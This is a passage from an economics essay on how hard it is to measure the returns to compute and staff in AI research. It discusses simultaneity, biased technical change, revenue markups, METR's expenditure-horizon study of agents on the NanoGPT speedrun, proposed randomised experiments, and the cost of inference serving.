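A small difference between the growth rates of compute and staff barely helps to separate their returns. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year and staff threefold, output would rise 28.6-fold over three years with elasticities of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for staff, and 33.9-fold with those values swapped. This 19% gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty about even one year's algorithmic progress.

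When two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of each estimated elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 in American productivity data, which makes the variance 19 times as large.

Griliches and Mairesse (1984), in *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*, met the same difficulty with 133 large American firms. Firms with more accumulated research were clearly more productive. But when Griliches and Mairesse looked only at changes within each firm over time, the relationship almost vanished. One possible reason they give is that research, physical capital and the general time trend rose together, leaving little independent variation. AI developers have grown much faster than those firms, but that doesn't help separate the returns to each input if all the inputs grow at once.

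### Substitution or technical change?

In *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change* (1978), Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products can't identify the elasticity of substitution, σ, if technical change may favour one input over another.

To see why, let B_K be the productivity of each unit of compute and B_L the productivity of each researcher. The CES function then combines B_K·K with B_L·L, and the cheapest mix satisfies

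ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (σ − 1)·ln(B_K/B_L)

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. The last term is missing from the price regression in the previous section.

At the hypothetical lab in that section, the price of compute fell tenfold relative to wages, and compute per researcher grew 1,000-fold. These figures give a σ of 3 if we omit the last term, but almost any value of σ fits them if we include it.

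| σ | Change in B_K/B_L needed to fit the same data |
|---|---|
| 3 | none |
| 2 | 10-fold rise |
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold rise |
| 0.5 | 100,000-fold fall |
| near 0 | 1,000-fold fall |

Data on output don't help identify the elasticity of substitution, σ. Each year has two unknown productivities and two observations to match, the level of output and the relative price of the inputs, so an economist can choose any σ and then find productivities that fit. On a contour map of output, each year's data show one point on a contour line and the slope at that point. σ describes how the slope changes along that line, but by the next year technical change has shifted the lines.

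Outside information can narrow the range. If engineers were confident that each unit of compute had become between one and ten times as productive relative to a researcher, σ would have to lie between 2 and 3. But AI research gives little basis for such confidence, because better algorithms raise the productivity of compute while coding assistants raise the productivity of researchers.

The usual solution is to assume that the bias in technical change follows a steady trend and add a time trend to the regression. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, object that this approach to the problem "simply assumes it away". Whitfill and Wu go further and include no time trend in their regressions. Adding one might not help much, because the price of compute has fallen fairly steadily, and with only 27 observations little variation would be left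 to estimate σ.

Economists disagree about whether adding more structure to the model can solve the problem. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* reports simulations in which estimating the production function and the spending rules together recovers σ better than estimating either alone. *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* applies a model of this kind to Canadian data with unusually consistent measures of inputs, and finds that σ is still poorly determined. Simulated data follow the researcher's assumptions, so the Canadian result is more relevant to AI.

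Oberfield and Raval, who estimated σ for American manufacturing, explain that estimating it requires a change in input prices that is unrelated to the bias of technical change. The falling price of AI compute is a poor candidate because cheaper chips encourage researchers to invent methods that use more compute, so the price and the bias probably move together. If compute's relative productivity rises as compute gets cheaper, the regression overstates σ when the true value is above 1 and understates it when the true value is below 1.

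### Revenue also reflects pricing power

Capability has no natural unit, so revenue is a tempting measure of output. But a developer that produces more usually has to cut its price to sell it all. Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Some unpleasant markup arithmetic*, give the relationship:

revenue elasticity = output elasticity × (η − 1)/η

Here η is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the output elasticity of compute is 0.6 and η is 3. Using 1% more compute raises output by 0.6% and lowers the price by 0.2%, so revenue rises by only 0.4%. Klette and Griliches described this downward bias in 1996.

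The correction requires knowing how much pricing power the developer has. A revenue elasticity of 0.4 could mean an output elasticity of 0.4 in a perfectly competitive market, 0.6 if η is 3, or 0.8 if η is 2. In a study of Chinese manufacturers, Pan finds that returns to scale are also hard to separate from the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost. For example, returns to scale of 1.2 with a markup of 1.5 give the same revenue data as returns to scale of 0.8 with no markup. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) shows that under general conditions revenue identifies neither the production function nor productivity.

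Bond and colleagues also show that if a firm maximises its current profit, the revenue elasticity of an input it can freely adjust equals that input's share of revenue. Applying this result to Anthropic's accounts would give a compute elasticity that fell from 2.5 in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. But the result doesn't hold here, because Anthropic buys most of its compute for future demand rather than to maximise current profit.

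Quality improvements bias the estimate in the other direction. Compute spent on research makes Claude better, which lets Anthropic sell more tokens at the same price or charge more per token. In a revenue regression, the extra revenue would appear as a return to compute even if the number of tokens stayed the same. Published token prices would only partly separate the two effects. Bond and colleagues find that even data on prices and quantities may not be enough when firms face different demand and productivity changes in complicated ways over time.

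### Borrowed ideas, unreleased models and poor measurements

Developers also learn from each other, through papers, staff who change jobs, and models trained on a rival's outputs. Suppose a developer's rate of progress has an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to its own research effort and 0.4 with respect to everyone else's. If all developers triple their effort, each one's rate of progress rises 2.2-fold, and a regression of that rate on the developer's own effort over time gives an elasticity of 0.7. If only one developer tripled its effort, its rate of progress would rise only 1.4-fold.

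Comparing developers in the same year removes the effect of any knowledge they all share, and would give an estimate of 0.3. This is the right figure for one company's budget but far too low for the whole industry. It could be too low even for the company, because developers who copy the leaders can progress rapidly with little research of their own.

Selective release causes a different problem. Suppose using ten times the training compute really adds 15 points to a model's ECI score, luck changes the score by −10, 0 or +10 points with equal probability, and developers release only models that score at least 130.

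| Relative training compute | Possible scores | Scores of released models | Average released score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 120, 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 10 | 125, 135, 145 | 135, 145 | 140 |
| 100 | 140, 150, 160 | 140, 150, 160 | 150 |

A regression on the released models gives 10 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15, because developers release small models only if they happen to perform unusually well for their size, but release large models even if they don't. The bias would shrink, or even reverse, if developers set a higher standard for releasing their largest models, for instance because those models cost more to serve.

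Errors in measuring an input usually push its elasticity towards zero. If the errors are random, the regression gives

estimated a = true a × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of true compute across the sample and E is the variance of the errors, both in logarithms. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.2 and outside estimates of compute are typically wrong by a factor of 3. Across models whose compute typically differs from the average by a factor of 10, the estimated elasticity is 0.16. Among leading developers in a single year, where the typical difference might be only a factor of 2, it is 0.06.

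### The standard remedies with a handful of developers

The simplest remedy for simultaneity is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each developer, as in Whitfill and Wu's regressions. The returns are then estimated only from changes over time. This assumes that ω never changes, which may be reasonable for the soil on a farm, but an AI developer's stock of ideas changes every year, which is the purpose of its research. Ackerberg and colleagues report that fixed effects have often produced implausibly low returns to capital and to scale, possibly because measurement errors matter more when only changes are used. Griliches and Mairesse (1995), in *Production Functions*, conclude that economists trying to avoid simultaneity moved to "thinner and thinner slices of data" and made other problems worse.

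A second remedy is an instrument, something that changes how much of an input a firm buys but has no other connection with its output. Input prices are the obvious choice, if they differ between firms for reasons unrelated to ideas or input quality. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 does not meet this condition, because the company paid it when it urgently needed more capacity.

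Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for wages relative to compute prices. They argue that local wages affect a developer's ratio of compute to staff only through the cost of labour. An F-statistic measures how well an instrument predicts the variable it stands in for, and economists commonly worry about values below 10. Their F-statistic was 125 in the version with research compute and 9.9 in the version with frontier experiments.

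The value of 125 is less reassuring than it looks. The regression has a constant for each developer, so only changes in local wages over time matter. If local wages mostly rose over the same years in which compute prices fell, the two would be strongly related even if neither affected the other. Research methods also changed in those years, which would violate the assumption that the instrument has no other connection with the outcome. Whitfill and Wu say they are still looking for better instruments.

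The most popular modern remedy, the control function, uses a firm's decisions to infer its ω. Olley and Pakes introduced it in 1996, assuming that among firms with the same capital, those with better prospects invest more. For example, if two AI developers have equal numbers of chips and one orders twice as many as the other for next year, it presumably has better ideas.

The method has two stages:

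1. The economist regresses output on labour and a flexible function of chips and chip orders. The function absorbs the effect of ω, so what remains should give the labour elasticity.
2. The economist predicts each developer's ω from its value a year earlier and treats the difference as a surprise. Chips ordered last year can't depend on this year's surprise, so the right compute elasticity is the one that makes the two uncorrelated.

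Levinsohn and Petrin (2003) replaced investment with purchases of intermediate inputs such as materials, which firms adjust more smoothly. Ackerberg and colleagues then found a flaw in the first stage of both methods. If a developer chooses its staff based on its chips and its ideas, the flexible function already accounts for staff numbers, leaving no separate variation from which to estimate the labour elasticity. Their version estimates every elasticity in the second stage.

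All three versions need strong assumptions, and frontier AI fits them poorly:

- **Better ideas must always lead to larger orders.** Suppose one developer wants 200,000 chips and another wants 150,000, but the supplier limits each to 100,000. Their orders are filled identically, so the economist infers identical ideas.
- **Nothing else unobserved may affect orders.** Developers also differ in their access to money, their relationships with chip suppliers and their forecasts of demand.
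- **Capital must be fixed before the year's surprises.** Multi-year contracts help here. However, about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was for short-term commitments, which it could adjust to current conditions.
- **Future productivity may depend only on present productivity and chance.** AI developers spend billions of dollars on research to raise it.
- **There must be many firms.** Even a simple quadratic function of chips and orders has six coefficients, and the standard method allows them to differ every year. Whitfill and Wu's data never cover more than four developers in a year.

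### Possible natural experiments

An event outside a developer's control could change its compute without changing its ideas. Late chip deliveries could do this, but most delays would be too short to have a measurable effect. Suppose a new data centre is meant to raise a developer's compute by half for a year, but opens three months late. Compute over the year is then 8% lower than planned. At an elasticity of 0.2, output is 1.7% lower, which is far less than the normal variation between models. The developer may also rent chips to fill the gap. A supplier may deliver first to the customers it considers most promising, which would reintroduce simultaneity.

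Export controls are a larger shock. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so an economist could compare Chinese developers with American ones before and after. Suppose Chinese developers' output ended up 10% lower than it would have been without the controls. If the controls halved their compute, the elasticity is 0.15. If stockpiles and rented foreign data centres limited the loss to 30%, it is 0.30. The economist would need to know how much compute they lost. The controls also gave Chinese developers a reason to invent more efficient methods, and may have changed their funding. Because all of them faced the same policy, adding more Chinese companies to the sample provides little independent evidence.

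Contract start dates look more promising. Developers agree the dates long in advance, so a large cluster can come online on a day that has little to do with the ideas researchers have that week. If the cluster doubled research compute while staff stayed the same, an elasticity of 0.2 would imply a 15% rise in the pace of research. An economist could look for the jump in something that responds quickly, such as the number of successful experiments each week, rather than in model releases, which come months later. However, researchers might postpone large experiments until the cluster opens, which would exaggerate the jump, and only the developer has the records needed to check.

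Even an exogenous change in compute would identify only the compute elasticity. Estimating the labour elasticity the same way would require a separate event that changed staff numbers, such as an unexpected visa restriction.

| Approach | Main bias | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Regression across released models | Developers with better ideas buy more compute | Compute elasticity too high, though selective release can lower it |
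| Growth of inputs and output over time | Inputs grow together, and developers learn from each other | Split between inputs unknown; return to a developer's own effort too high |
| Cost shares | Developers can't adjust their inputs freely | Too low for an input in short supply |
| Price regression for σ | Technical change favours one input | Away from 1, if compute becomes relatively more productive as it gets cheaper |
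| Revenue as output | Higher output lowers prices | Too low, unless compute also improves quality |
| Fixed effects | Measurement errors matter more, and ideas change | Too low if errors dominate, too high if changing ideas do |
| Local wages as an instrument | Wages rise while research methods change | Unknown |
| Control functions | Rationing hides differences in ideas | Usually too high for inputs that respond to ideas |
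| Export controls or chip delays | Developers replace part of the lost compute | Too low if the economist overstates the loss |
| Contract start dates | Researchers save experiments for the new cluster | Too high |

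## Research experiments and surveys of researchers

Instead of waiting for an outside event to change a developer's inputs, economists can change the inputs themselves, or ask researchers what a change would do. Very little work of this kind exists. The most detailed example is a study that METR (2026) published in July, which compares what people and AI agents achieve with the same money on one small training problem. (An agent here is a language model that writes code and runs experiments on its own.)

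### The expenditure horizon

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed prediction loss on eight H100 chips, but may change almost anything else about the training recipe. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets, and human researchers are better value on larger ones.

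METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records to estimate how much work people need to speed up training. The six records took 142 hours of work and sped up training by 9.8% in total, or 14.5 hours per 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each record from its code and the surrounding discussion. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1% for records since January 2025, but they were about 37% too low for the six records the contributors had described. Correcting for this gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

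This figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the correction alone runs from about $1,600 to $3,900. The six records ranged from 4 to 53 hours per 1%. One contributor also reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR leaves out. Its main text mentions only "several days". Spread over his 18 records, 500 hours would add 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 that METR counted.

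The cost of a 1% speed-up hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the idea production function, this corresponds to a β near 0, meaning that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Before January 2025, a 1% speed-up had cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly importing techniques that other people had already paid to develop.

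METR then gave six AI models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, up to $10,000 each over five days. The money covered running the model and using 32 H100s for experiments. Every run started from record 78, at 85.6 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found only improvements that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons are $0. The other four models have horizons of $600 to $3,300.

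The next table shows how the two best results change with the assumed cost of human work. Dividing each horizon by that cost gives the speed-up the agent reached at that budget.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | GPT-5.5 horizon | GPT-5.5 speed-up | Opus 4.8 horizon | Opus 4.8 speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | 0.16% | $120 | 0.12% |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | 0.92% | $3,300 | 1.32% |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | 0.94% | $14,400 | 1.44% |

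A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, so the dollar figures mean little by themselves. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 budget, so it was presumably calculated by assuming no further progress. The shape of the curves is more informative. GPT-5.5's speed-up grew almost sixfold between $160 and $2,300, then barely changed between $2,300 and $9,400. At METR's central estimate, spending that last $7,100 on people would have added another 2.8%.

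Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which METR attributes to an inefficient set-up that kept all the chips available all the time. But cheaper experiments would not raise the horizon much. Even if Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.44% at no cost, its horizon at $2,500 per 1% would be only $3,600.

Some of the gains were also of doubtful value. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

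On this task, returns to human labour were roughly constant, while returns to AI labour were good at first but soon close to zero. The study provides less evidence about compute, because METR did not vary it separately. One contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The contributor with 18 records spent about $3,000 on chips, or $170 a record, compared with roughly $3,600 of labour per record at METR's averages. Compute was therefore about 4% of his costs, compared with at least 52% of Anthropic's spending on research, development and administration. But he was paying out of his own pocket and trying to save money, so the low share may reflect his budget rather than the value of compute. The agents are better evidence that ideas were the bottleneck, since they had 32 chips and still ran out of good ideas.

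### From a two-minute run to a frontier model

One speedrun attempt costs about 40 cents at $2 per chip-hour, so almost anyone can afford to test an idea, even with the repeats needed to average out noise. METR points out that developers may not know whether a change to frontier pretraining works until they have spent millions of dollars. The scarce input is likely to be good ideas in the speedrun and compute in frontier pretraining, so the speedrun's balance between labour and compute probably doesn't hold for frontier pretraining.

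Individual discoveries from the speedrun sometimes help train larger models. A contributor invented the Muon optimiser for the speedrun, and developers have since used it to train models thousands of times larger. The maintainer thought the agents' changes were less likely to help other models.

The study may also understate what AI contributes. Record 78 already included AI-generated improvements, which left fewer easy ones to find. METR tested agents working alone, whereas researchers mostly use them as assistants. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on this contest. Such training would make the agents look better than they would on an unfamiliar problem.

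### Why two agents are worth less than two researchers

If $1,000 spent on an agent beats $1,000 spent on a person, running the agent twice ought to be a bargain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it may not be. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while an agent picks faster but can reach only the low ones:

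share of apples left = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach (not the λ of the research function), x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 1 per $1,000.

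| Spending | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon is about $3,400, the budget at which the two columns meet. A sensible developer would switch to people earlier, once the next dollar finds as many apples either way. That happens when spending on the agent reaches

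x_A = (1/r_A)·ln(λ·(r_A − r_H)/((1 − λ)·r_H))

or $1,350 in the example. A developer with $10,000 would spend the other $8,650 on people and find 67% of the apples, compared with 63% from people alone.

In this model, a new generation of agents brings a one-time gain rather than a lasting acceleration. Once the agents have made the discoveries within their reach, people continue to find the same fraction of the remaining discoveries per dollar as before. The gains could still compound if each generation's discoveries put enough new ones within reach of the next generation.

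A single elasticity of substitution can't describe how agents replace people in AI research, because agents substitute perfectly for people in finding easy improvements but not at all in finding hard ones. The return to AI labour therefore depends on how much of it the developer has already used.

METR's flattening curves fit the model well, but they also fit other explanations, such as agents losing track of long projects. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, AI's help to human researchers, and the possibility that a human discovery exposes new easy improvements. Its calibration is loose, since Cunningham and Shetty equate what agents could find in March 2026 with about a week of professional work in one passage and a month in another.

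### A randomised experiment

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. Random assignment would break the link between good ideas and large budgets that biases the observational estimates. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 1 and compute stays fixed, that share reduces the effective return to automated research to a third of its original value, which puts all their estimates below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

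Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and experimental compute, because varying compute alone would not reveal σ. They also suggest using AI labour in place of people to save money.

A simple version would have four groups of teams, all improving the same training recipe. One group gets a basic allowance of compute and labour, one gets 16 times the compute, one gets 16 times the labour, and one gets 16 times both. The table shows how much each group's research effort would exceed the basic group's if compute and labour have equal weights in a CES function.

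| σ | 16× compute | 16× labour | 16× both | Product of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 16 | 39 |

The inputs are complements if the product of the separate gains is smaller than the joint gain, and substitutes if it is larger. This test works for any CES weights. It also works when doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because the same exponent then applies to every gain.

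The allowances have to differ this much because a small change in compute would have similar effects at very different values of σ. If compute only doubled, research effort would rise by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2, and chance variation could easily hide that difference.

Even the 16-fold design needs many teams. Suppose progress rises with the square root of research effort, and teams with the same inputs typically differ from the average by a factor of two. Reliably distinguishing a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 would then take about 27 teams per group. If each basic team had one researcher, the experiment would need more than 900 researchers. With AI agents, it might cost about $570,000, assuming the largest allowance is $10,000, split evenly between running the agents and running their experiments.

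The apple-picking model suggests that agents could quickly exhaust the improvements they can find. All four groups may then finish at nearly the same point, and the experiment could not be used to estimate σ. A trial of a few weeks could also understate σ for a whole company, which has time to change its research methods when compute becomes scarce.

The experiment could also help settle whether the right input is raw compute or the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ from company records depend on which is used. Evaluators would repeat the experiment with recipes intended for larger models, to see whether the same progress takes proportionally more experimental compute, as the near-frontier measure assumes. Ho and Whitfill concede that checking this at full scale would take a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

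σ may differ between research problems. In the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) imagines searching a landscape for its highest point. If the height at each spot is random, reasoning can't help, and progress depends on how many spots researchers can test. If the heights follow a pattern, good reasoning can reduce the number of tests needed. So σ could be close to zero for one kind of algorithm and well above zero for another.

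No published study appears to have randomised both inputs. The closest is *TasteVal* (2026), which varied how much an AI model thinks while doing research. It ran Claude Opus 5 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. The compute multiplier, which measures the value of the model's research decisions, rose with the amount of thinking across the four settings.

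That is evidence against the extreme case in which extra AI labour is useless without extra experiments. It also suggests that Opus 5 had not yet reached the kind of plateau METR found with older models, though the tasks were different. Estimating σ would require varying experimental compute as well.

### Asking researchers

Cunningham and colleagues also propose a much cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with

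- twice the researchers and the same compute,
- twice the compute and the same researchers,
- twice as much of both.

They report no answers, and no published survey appears to have asked these questions, so there is no median or spread to compare with the other estimates.

The answers would need to be very precise. Suppose a manager expects 20% more progress from doubling researchers, 30% from doubling compute and 60% from doubling both. These answers imply a σ of about 0.76. If the manager had said 35% for compute, the implied σ would be about 1.2, which would make the inputs substitutes rather than complements. Asking about a 16-fold change would separate the cases better, but few managers have experienced one.

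The answers would probably be biased too. A manager waiting for chips may remember every delayed experiment and forget the ideas that nobody had time to develop. Managers may also exaggerate the value of whatever they want from the next budget. They know their own team's needs best, and may overlook that their extra chips would come from another team, or that a discovery would help the whole company. "Progress" has no agreed unit, so one manager may mean completed experiments and another a better model.

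The nearest existing evidence comes from interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. One question was whether companies would release models that could do AI research or keep them for internal use. In ten interviews, limited compute came up as a reason not to release them, because chips that are serving customers can't be used for research at the same time.

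One participant, who had left a frontier company, speculated that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million of AI researchers' pay once AI systems can replace researchers. The figures were illustrative. If the same ratio applied to the last dollar spent today, developers should be quickly moving money from salaries to chips.

The sample is also unlikely to be representative. Only 14% of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. They found many of these people through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through recommendations from earlier participants. They cite two other interview studies, which cover bottlenecks more directly but had only eight and five participants.

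Larger surveys have instead asked people how much AI tools raise their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported a 1.4- to 2-fold increase, well below the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported. These figures reflect the value of AI assistance with the compute people already have, so they don't measure what more chips or more colleagues would add.

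Company records could provide a check on such opinions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that developers track how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour. Shortly before a large new cluster opens, a developer could also ask managers to predict what their teams will achieve with it, then compare the predictions with the results. Managers who predicted accurately would be worth asking about changes the company has not yet made.

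## Deployment studies: what compute returns once a model is in use

A developer earns nothing from a finished model until it runs the model for customers. Serving them is a second stage of production, with its own costs and its own returns to compute.

### What an answer costs to produce

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers therefore serve many users together (batching), so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for every user in the batch. Each conversation also needs its own cache of the model's intermediate results for the earlier text, which the chips have to read as well.

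Suppose a server with eight chips rents for $16 an hour, holds 640 gigabytes in memory and reads 25,000 gigabytes a second. It runs a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, which take up 140 gigabytes, and each conversation needs a 3-gigabyte cache. With n users, generating one token for each user takes (140 + 3n)/25,000 seconds.

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
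|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | $25.42 |
| 10 | 147 | $3.02 |
| 50 | 86 | $1.03 |
| 150 | 42 | $0.70 |

Batching cuts the cost 36-fold, but each user waits longer. The savings stop growing at about 166 users, when the caches fill the server's memory. To serve more users, the developer needs a second server, and two full servers produce exactly twice as many tokens as one.

A smaller cache lowers the cost further. *Position* cites DeepSeek's claim that its V4 model needs about a tenth as much cache as its V3.2 model for very long texts. Outsiders had not yet replicated this. In the example, a cache of 0.3 gigabytes would cut the cost with 150 users from $0.70 to $0.22.

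Idle capacity raises the cost again. *Position* estimates that real systems use 30% to 70% of their capacity. In the example, the cost rises from $0.70 to $1.00 at 70% use and to $2.33 at 30%. A developer with customers in many time zones can keep its servers busier, so size brings some advantage in serving, but only until the servers are full.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. The 3.5 joules per token in the first section came from a batch of eight. An average data centre draws 1.56 times as much power as its computers use, mostly because of cooling, so a million tokens take about 1.5 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 15 cents, compared with $3.64 for renting the example server with eight users. But a site with no spare power can't produce more tokens, even if its electricity is cheap.

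A chip's peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many customers it can serve, because serving depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An economist who measured serving inputs in H100-equivalents would mistake much of that difference for higher productivity.

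### Spreading the training bill

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training a model, and serving it costs $1 per million tokens. If customers use 100 trillion tokens, the average cost is $6 per million. If they use 1,000 trillion, it is $1.50. The average falls because the training cost is spread over more tokens, but each additional million tokens still costs $1 to serve. Serving has constant returns, since twice as many chips produce twice as many tokens.

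Increasing returns can appear when the developer also enlarges the training run. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* derives them from two assumptions. First, doubling inference compute, I, doubles the output of a given model. Second, a developer can cut training compute, T, tenfold and keep output the same by using 10^c times as much inference compute. Only one kind of function satisfies both:

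output = constant × I × T^c

The elasticity of output is 1 for inference compute and c for training compute, so returns to scale are 1 + c. If c = 1, doubling both quadruples output. If c = 0, a larger training run adds nothing to output and returns to scale are constant, although the average cost would still fall as the cost of training was spread over more customers.

Epoch AI holds prices fixed in this argument and expects the trade to work only over a few orders of magnitude. The assumption that output grows in proportion to the number of copies also suits some work better than others. Two thousand copies of a model can serve twice as many customers as one thousand, but they may not solve a single research problem twice as fast.

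### Trading training compute for inference compute

The value of c comes from studies of how far extra compute at inference can replace a larger training run. The standard reference, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), compares several techniques for doing this.

| Technique | Saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more text | Inference ÷5 | Training ×16 |
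| Search through possible moves (the board game Hex, at low skill) | Training ÷10 | Inference ×40 |
| Try repeatedly, with expensive checking | Training ÷10 | Inference ×28 |
| Try repeatedly, with cheap checking | Training ÷1,000 | Inference ×1,000,000 |

Repeated attempts help because a model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten. This helps only if a person or program can pick out the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, but it can't easily tell which of ten business plans is best.

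In every row, the developer gives up a larger multiple of one kind of compute than it saves of the other, so c is between about 1.5 and 2 when the developer saves on training, but only 0.6 when it saves on inference. Epoch AI's single value of about 1 lies between them. Pruning, which removes the least important parameters, was an exception. In the largest vision models tested, it cut inference compute tenfold while using about five times the training compute. An earlier report in the same project considered a CES function for this trade-off and concluded that it might not fit well enough, partly because each technique stops working beyond some point.

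These estimates predate reasoning models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared the best models, including reasoning models, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. He calls the difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

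That ratio counts tokens, and a larger model uses more compute for each one. Suppose both models follow the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. The smaller has 91 billion parameters and the larger 289 billion, so each of the larger model's tokens takes 3.2 times as much compute. If the larger model uses 500 tokens for an answer and the smaller one 7,200, the smaller uses about 4.6 times as much compute per answer. Measured in compute, c is then about 0.66, compared with 1.16 in tokens. The smaller model saves 9 × 10^24 operations in training, but its extra compute per answer cancels that saving after about 9 billion answers. The best model size therefore depends on how much a developer expects customers to use the model.

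The comparison is also observational. It averages the ten best models in each group, which come from different developers and dates, so better algorithms may account for some of the tokens saved. Token totals also combine different ways of using tokens. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one long chain of reasoning, a vote among many answers and a search over partial answers are not interchangeable, even with the same budget.

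OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b offer a cleaner test. The company released them on the same day and trained the second with nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests how well agents use tools while helping customers, the smaller model gained more per token. Extra reasoning thus seems to substitute for training compute when tasks are easier, but to depend on it when they are harder. Ruiloba Portilla claims at one point in the conclusion that the substitution works best on hard tasks, which doesn't fit these gains per token.

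In every half-year he studied, scores also levelled off as models used more tokens. Past that point, only more training or better algorithms would raise them, and training and inference compute behave as strong complements.

### A randomised trial with 13 models

Test scores don't measure how much a better model helps the people who use it. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included analysing an experiment, evaluating contracts, revising a financial report and preparing slides. Each participant was randomly assigned to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. Experienced professionals graded the results, and participants who received at least 5 out of 7 had their $15 payment doubled.

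Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81% and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Among the models, working time fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released.

Merali reports that a tenfold increase in training compute cut working time by 6.3%. The regression coefficient is −0.0608 on the logarithm of time, which implies 5.9% less time. (The 6.3% is the matching rise in speed.) The elasticity is

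−0.0608/ln 10 = −0.026

so 1% more training compute cuts working time by 0.026%. Doubling training compute would save about 28 seconds on a 26-minute task. Unlike capability, working time has a natural unit, so nobody can change this elasticity by choosing another scale.

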